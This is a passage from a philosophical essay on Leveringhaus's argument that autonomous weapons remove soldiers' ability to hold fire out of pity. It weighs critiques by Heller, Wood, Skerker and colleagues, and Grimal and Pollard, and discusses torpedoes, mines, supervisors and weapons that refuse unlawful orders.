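| Defending soldiers | 120 | 125 |
| Total | 190 | 135 |

The machines kill five defenders whom human attackers would have spared out of pity, but overall they save 55 lives. Heller would send the machines. Someone who believes that being killed by a machine's choice violates a person's dignity would refuse, because 125 people would suffer that wrong. Leveringhaus has to weigh the 55 lives against the loss of human agency. That figure already accounts for the five men whom pity would have saved, so he can weigh only the value of the ability to hold fire itself against it. He holds that the gain must be high, but he gives no way of telling whether 55 lives is enough.

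Suppose the machines would save only one life, a civilian's. If Leveringhaus still refuses to send them, he has to tell her family that she died so that soldiers could keep the freedom to spare their enemies. If he agrees, the ability to hold fire does not outweigh even one life, and it matters to the choice only when the same number of people would die either way.

In his 2025 reply, Heller calls it "ethically problematic" to reject autonomous weapons even if they would cause fewer civilian casualties and less unnecessary suffering among combatants, and he names Leveringhaus as someone who does so. Leveringhaus's 2022 position permits the weapons when they save enough lives, so Heller's criticism is fair only where they would save some lives but not enough for Leveringhaus to permit them.

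Leveringhaus could point out that societies accept some deaths for the sake of freedom. States let people drive for pleasure, though some drivers kill pedestrians. But most pedestrians also benefit from living in a place where people may drive, while the civilians at the river get almost nothing from the attackers' freedom to spare enemy soldiers.

A better defence is that real planners cannot forecast deaths exactly. The forecast would come from an army that wants the weapon, perhaps with help from the company selling it, so a forecast that it would save one life means very little. This is a sensible reason to demand a large gain, but it rests on distrust of forecasts, and anyone could accept it without caring about human agency.

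### Two attempts at a firmer basis

Leveringhaus can make this trade only because he thinks the enemy combatant has no claim against attack. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), think the combatant does have one when the attacker is a machine. They do not mention Leveringhaus, but their argument would fix the weakest part of his.

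They start from the idea that soldiers on both sides have a duty to protect their own people. Neither side could do this if the other side's soldiers kept their full right not to be attacked, so we can think of soldiers who volunteer as ceding that right to one another, within the rules of war. But a person can cede such a right only to someone who can have duties in return, which requires understanding what a human life is worth. People understand this because they have lives of their own to lose. Machines lack this understanding, so no soldier has ceded the right to them. An officer who sends a machine is therefore passing on a permission that was given only to her, like an accountant who is allowed to read a client's papers but forwards them to another firm.

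Skerker and colleagues think it matters that the attacker has the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not he uses it. This capacity includes being able to judge whether to exercise a right. Their example is a landlord who delays evicting a tenant because the tenant has fallen seriously ill. This ability is very close to the freedom Leveringhaus wants to protect, and on their view it would not matter how rarely soldiers used it.

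On this account, a machine that killed Graves's bather would wrong him, and the army could not simply weigh the lives it saved against that wrong. Skerker and colleagues leave open whether saving enough lives could still justify the killing. But to adopt their view, Leveringhaus would have to give up his answer to the dignity objection, which was that the programmer decides who should die and the machine only carries out the decision. If that is right, the programmer kills the bather, and enemy soldiers like her are the people to whom he ceded his right. Skerker and colleagues have to deny that the person who deploys the weapon is the one who targets him.

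The soldiers in their model accept the rules of war partly because the rules let armies do their work with less suffering. If machines reduced the suffering further, it is not obvious why these soldiers would refuse to let enemy officers use them.

The international lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky quote Leveringhaus's 2016 article at length and agree that a machine lacks the ability not to shoot. They go further and treat the freedom to refrain as part of human dignity. It does not matter to them whether a soldier refuses to pull the trigger out of compassion, on principle, or on an impulse he cannot explain. They think this spares them from answering Heller's point about anger and fear, but it does so only in part, because an inexplicable impulse may also make a soldier shoot.

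Their more persuasive point is that the laws of war permit soldiers to attack lawful targets but do not oblige them to, which leaves room for restraint. An autonomous weapon systematically uses force up to the legal limit. A programmer could set a stricter limit, but nobody could make an exception for a particular man after launch.

Shany and Shereshevsky would turn Leveringhaus's moral consideration into a legal requirement that a human be able to intervene during each attack. They find some support for this in the laws of war and more in international human rights law. They also appeal to dignity, which Leveringhaus deliberately kept out of his argument. Such an appeal would normally rule out weighing dignity against lives saved, but they claim only that it makes the weapons harder to defend on practical grounds. They, too, would therefore have to say how many lives saved would justify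 using the weapons at the river crossing.

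## Do autonomous weapons take that ability away?

Leveringhaus claims that once an out-of-the-loop weapon is on its way, no human can hold fire. Critics reply that a human has already made the decision, that soldiers using much older weapons also gave up the chance to hold fire, and that a machine could itself refuse to attack.

### A person has already decided

Heller thinks the word "decide" misleads people who object to machines deciding over life and death. An autonomous weapon applies targeting rules that people gave it before launch. In one example he quotes, the weapon aims and fires if the camera image matches one in the database with a probability above 95 per cent, and otherwise keeps searching. Nobody can list in advance every target that will fit the rule, but whoever chose the rule has decided to kill the people who fit it.

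Leveringhaus agrees with most of this, since he calls these robots "executors" of their programmers' decisions. His objection is therefore that the human decision comes too early, not that it is missing. A rifleman who decides at dawn to shoot any enemy he sees has to decide again when one appears, even if he only confirms his earlier decision. The programmer decides once, before anyone has seen the person the weapon will kill.

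The ICRC made a similar complaint in a 2018 report that Heller discusses. It objected that the user of an autonomous weapon orders attacks on any vehicle with a certain signature, within so many square kilometres, over the next minutes or hours, rather than an immediate attack on a specific vehicle at a specific street corner. This complaint is about what the user intends at launch, while Leveringhaus's is about what she can undo afterwards. A missile that nobody can recall, fired at one particular tank, avoids the ICRC's complaint, but nobody can call off the attack in the few seconds before it hits.

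In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Nathan Wood (2026) develops the idea that the decision belongs to the user. He calls a system "will-extending" if its users understand it well enough to foresee what it will do and to limit it. Suppose an officer wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and sends a machine that can do so. Each vehicle it attacks is one she meant to destroy. She can limit the machine by choosing one with a short range or a small payload, and by setting it to shut down after an hour. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that relies on radar, sound and ground vibrations, and so cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. A responsible officer would keep it away from building sites, or use it on farmland only at night, when the farmers have gone home.

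Wood borrows a distinction between the policy loop, in which people set the rules, and the firing loop, in which the weapon applies them. He thinks it is enough for people to be in the policy loop. He makes an exception for weapons that keep learning in the field, because their users could not foresee what the weapons would do.

This is a good answer to the critics Wood has in mind, who say that people control a weapon only if they control each attack. But a person can control a weapon in Wood's sense and still be unable to reconsider, as one of his examples shows. He imagines a smart thermostat that he can set only early in the morning. It cools his office because he is wearing a thick sweater, although a colleague who must not get cold is coming to a meeting. Wood says the thermostat is still under his control, and that if he forgot about his colleague, the fault is his.

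That seems right if he forgot. But suppose the colleague calls at noon to say that he has fallen ill. Wood has done nothing wrong, and the thermostat is still under his control in the sense he intends, but the room will be cold. The thermostat extends the will he had that morning. An autonomous weapon likewise extends the will its user had at launch, but Leveringhaus is concerned with what that user may want later.

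The limits that Wood recommends do reduce the loss. A weapon that searches one valley and shuts down after an hour leaves people unable to change their minds for at most an hour, compared with a month for a weapon on a month-long ocean patrol. But a time limit does not let the officer see the people the weapon finds.

### Torpedoes, mines and bombers

If deciding in advance takes away the ability to hold back, armies gave up that ability long ago. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US Defense Department institute, presents long-range artillery, strategic bombing and precision weapons as stages in a long trend that has moved those who use force further from those it harms. On this view, AI speeds up the trend but does not change its moral structure. We can test this view against Leveringhaus's argument by asking, for each older weapon, when a person could last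 hold back and what that person knew at the time.

Heller describes the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s. A helicopter crew drops it when sonar detects a submarine, and it then seeks any submarine within range, not necessarily the one they detected. The crew can hold back until they release it. But they have evidence that a submarine is there, and the torpedo runs for only minutes.

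The CAPTOR mine, which the United States used during the Cold War, is a harder case for Leveringhaus. It lay in deep water, distinguished Soviet submarines from friendly ones by their sound, and fired a torpedo at any Soviet submarine that came within range. The last chance to hold back came when someone activated the mine, perhaps long before any submarine approached. Leveringhaus might call it automated and not autonomous, since it responded in a fixed way to one kind of signal, but that distinction would not give anyone a later chance to spare a submarine. By his argument, CAPTOR was as objectionable as a modern robot that hunts submarines.

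Heller also points to barrage fire, in which gunners shell an area without aiming at a particular target. They do not choose their victims any more than the programmer of an autonomous weapon does, but they have a much better chance to reconsider, because they fire many rounds and can stop after any of them. If an observer reports that the enemy soldiers are running away, the battery commander can let them go, even though they are still lawful targets, and only the shells already in the air will land.

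Leveringhaus himself raises NATO's bombing during the 1999 Kosovo war. Pilots flew at 15,000 feet to coordinates they had been given, released their bombs and went home without seeing their targets. An unguided bomb takes about half a minute to fall from that height. A pilot could hold back until he released it, but he saw nobody he might have pitied.

Leveringhaus replies that even this pilot has to decide whether to "push the button", whereas out-of-the-loop weapons remove human agency entirely after deployment. This reply is incomplete, because someone also pushes a button to launch an autonomous weapon, and a pilot whose bomb is falling is as helpless as a programmer whose robot is on its way. But the pilot presses his button shortly before the bomb lands, above a target that someone has already picked out, and he can turn back if headquarters calls off the attack during his approach.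 The programmer may press hers days before the attack, when nobody knows whom it will kill. This difference in timing can be very large, but it is one of degree, and it disappears in the case of CAPTOR.

Heller concludes that autonomous weapons do not differ in kind from older ones in what they can attack, and that they may be far more accurate. Accuracy matters a great deal to nearby civilians, but it does not answer Leveringhaus's argument, because he already assumes a weapon that makes no mistakes.

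Leveringhaus accepts much of the comparison with older weapons and concludes that many established weapons are "more morally problematic than commonly assumed". He can therefore no longer say that autonomous weapons are the first to take the ability away. But he asks only for a good justification for weapons that limit human agency, not a ban on all of them, so it isn't a serious objection that his argument also counts against torpedoes and artillery. A navy could offer such a justification for CAPTOR, since few civilians travel by submarine and no other way of attacking a submerged vessel would have let a sailor see its crew.

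### Supervisors who cannot intervene

Supervised weapons seem to preserve the ability to hold fire, but Leveringhaus admits that in practice the operator's power to intervene may be "vanishingly small". In that case, he says, there is less reason to regard autonomous weapons as morally unique.

Misselhorn gives reasons to expect this, besides the difficulty of staying alert for hours. A supervisor usually depends on information from the system, and without independent data he may not be able to correct the system's mistakes. He also knows that the system has passed many quality checks, so he may trust its judgement over his own. Misselhorn is discussing how people catch a machine's mistakes, but depending on the system's information can also make it harder to show mercy, because a display that correctly marks a man as an enemy soldier may not show that he is taking a bath.

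Even a weapon that needs human approval for every attack may offer little protection. Wood warns about decision-support systems, which use AI to recommend targets. If people simply defer to the recommendations, he writes, they become "meat-robots pressing buttons", and the system is "will-offloading". He thinks an officer who carefully plans an attack by an autonomous weapon exercises more judgement than people who defer in this way. Project Maven's 80 targets an hour would leave an operator 45 seconds for each. That may be enough time to check a location, but hardly enough to consider whether a lawful attack should happen.

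Leveringhaus's technical assumptions date from 2016 and 2022, and armies have since moved closer to the weapons he imagined. Autonomy itself is decades old. Michael Horowitz estimates in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. In September 2026 a Swedish drone picked its own target and bombed it, though it relied on a map drawn by people (Amir 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*). That month General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American forces must assume they will be "hunted by autonomous systems" (Harper 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). Some American work is still experimental, such as the unmanned systems that soldiers tested at Fort Bragg in August, which could help troops breach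 obstacles (Oliverio 2026, *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*). ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from an American advocacy group, argues that the most urgent issue is the spread of modern AI into many more kinds of military operation, rather than full autonomy as such. Critics at a Washington hearing in September similarly warned that AI may select targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

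Weapons that can attack on their own often have a human supervisor. Heller noted in 2023 that people normally supervise Russia's Lancet drones and Ukraine's Punishers, so it was unclear whether either had ever been used fully autonomously. For weapons like these, Leveringhaus's argument depends on whether the supervisor has enough time and information to call off an attack.

### A machine that refuses

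Leveringhaus assumes that a machine will carry out its programming. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, the international lawyers Grimal and Pollard (2021) argue that future machines should sometimes refuse orders. They start from the rules for soldiers, which vary between countries. An American soldier may disobey an order only if it is clearly unlawful, while in Germany an order must also be compatible with human dignity and serve a military purpose.

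Grimal and Pollard propose "robot rules of engagement". The machine would keep checking whether its target was legitimate and whether the expected harm was proportionate. It would also check whether an order stemmed from a human failing such as revenge or self-preservation, and would reject even a lawful order that did. They compare this to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's error. They acknowledge that such systems can fail. In 2019 airlines had to ground the Boeing 737 Max after a malfunctioning anti-stall system contributed to a series of incidents.

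They also mention an objection that soldiers need agency and nuanced reasoning to disobey an unlawful order. Their answer relies on future machines that make decisions well enough to seem conscious. But a much simpler weapon can refuse in some cases, such as by aborting an attack when it detects too many civilians near the target.

But refusing an unlawful attack is different from sparing a lawful target. A machine that followed Grimal and Pollard's rules would not bomb Sparrow's column of surrendering soldiers. It would also spare the German whom Robert Graves saw in the bath if the officer who ordered the attack wanted revenge. If she only wanted to weaken the enemy, the order would satisfy the rules and the machine would kill him. The rules screen for faults in the person who gives the order, whereas Graves held back because of the man he saw.

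In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, a 2026 essay for the University of Southern Denmark, Holland Michel finds a drawback in weapons that refuse unlawful orders. He compares them to a chatbot that will not explain how to make mustard gas. He argues that a commander whose weapon refuses an illegal attack has not obeyed the law, because the machine has stopped him from breaking it and so has taken away his capacity to follow it deliberately. Holland Michel calls the result "some third thing", neither compliance nor non-compliance. Many people would welcome such weapons, and Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order.

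This overstates the loss. A driver whose car cannot exceed the speed limit can still choose to drive slowly, and a commander whose weapon will not carry out illegal attacks can still choose to give only lawful orders. Civilians in the path of an illegal attack would surely prefer such a weapon. Still, Holland Michel is right that preventing a wrong is different from choosing to do right, and Leveringhaus needs a similar distinction if machines become able to spare people.

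### A weapon that spares naked soldiers

Suppose engineers build a weapon that recognises naked soldiers and never attacks them. It would spare the German in his bath, whom Graves refused to shoot but the sergeant shot. If holding fire is valuable because it saves lives, this weapon does better than the two British soldiers, and improving the software of autonomous weapons would answer Leveringhaus's objection.

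This rule would not protect George Orwell's half-dressed man, but engineers might not need to write a separate rule for each case. They could train a model on many soldiers' judgements to predict whether a merciful soldier would fire in a new situation. If its predictions were good enough, a weapon that used the model would spare the same people a soldier would spare out of pity.

A cruder weapon could spare one in ten lawful targets, chosen at random. It might save more lives than pity does, but nobody would call it merciful. So people who admire Graves for sparing the German care about more than the outcome. They also care that he had a reason, and that the reason was something he saw in the German. The trained model would come closer to what they admire, because the soldiers whose judgements it copied had such reasons.

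Leveringhaus could reply that no person chooses mercy when these weapons hold their fire. But that is hard to reconcile with his answer to the dignity objection. If a programmer who orders attacks on combatants decides that they will die, then a programmer who exempts naked soldiers decides to show them mercy, though in advance and for a whole class of people.

She still lacks the chance to reconsider. Suppose the enemy learns of the exemption, and soldiers undress before they charge across open ground with their rifles. Graves could see that this was a different situation and shoot, but once the weapon is out of reach, she cannot change the rule or exempt someone because she has learned something new about him. Better programming makes such cases rarer, which makes the chance to reconsider less valuable. If Leveringhaus thinks that a great deal is lost even when the machine spares everyone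 a merciful soldier would spare, he must rely on the claim in his book that the freedom to refuse has value in itself. That view is coherent, but it would give the German in the bath no reason to prefer Graves and the sergeant to the machine.

### Whether soldiers could have done otherwise

Leveringhaus might say that the merciful machine could not have done anything else, because its software determined its action. But human actions may be determined too, as Misselhorn points out. She gives the example of a chess program that plays far better than its programmers. They cannot directly determine its move in a particular position, so she thinks it is wrong to attribute its decisions to them. The software does determine the program's moves, but if the laws of nature determine everything that happens, they determine people's actions too, and she does not think this would stop people from being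 agents. Making an action random would not make it any more the agent's own.

Heller denies that the weapon decides anything, and Misselhorn disagrees. This is partly because they mean different choices. With a chess program, for example, the programmers chose that it should try to win, and the program chose to move the knight. Leveringhaus's distinction between macro-choice and micro-choice allows for both.

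Determinism is a greater problem for his contrast between soldiers and machines. If "the ability to do otherwise" means freedom from prior causes, his argument depends on a disputed theory of free will. He can avoid this by using the phrase in its everyday sense. Graves could have fired, meaning that he would have fired if he had seen the German differently. But the machine has a similar ability, because it would have fired if the German had been dressed.

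The difference must then lie in why each of them holds fire. Misselhorn thinks machines can process morally relevant information but so far feel neither compassion nor guilt. Leveringhaus could therefore base his contrast on Graves's feeling for the man in the bath rather than on Graves's freedom. The argument would then hold even if determinism is true, but it would no longer apply to a machine that could feel pity and act on it.
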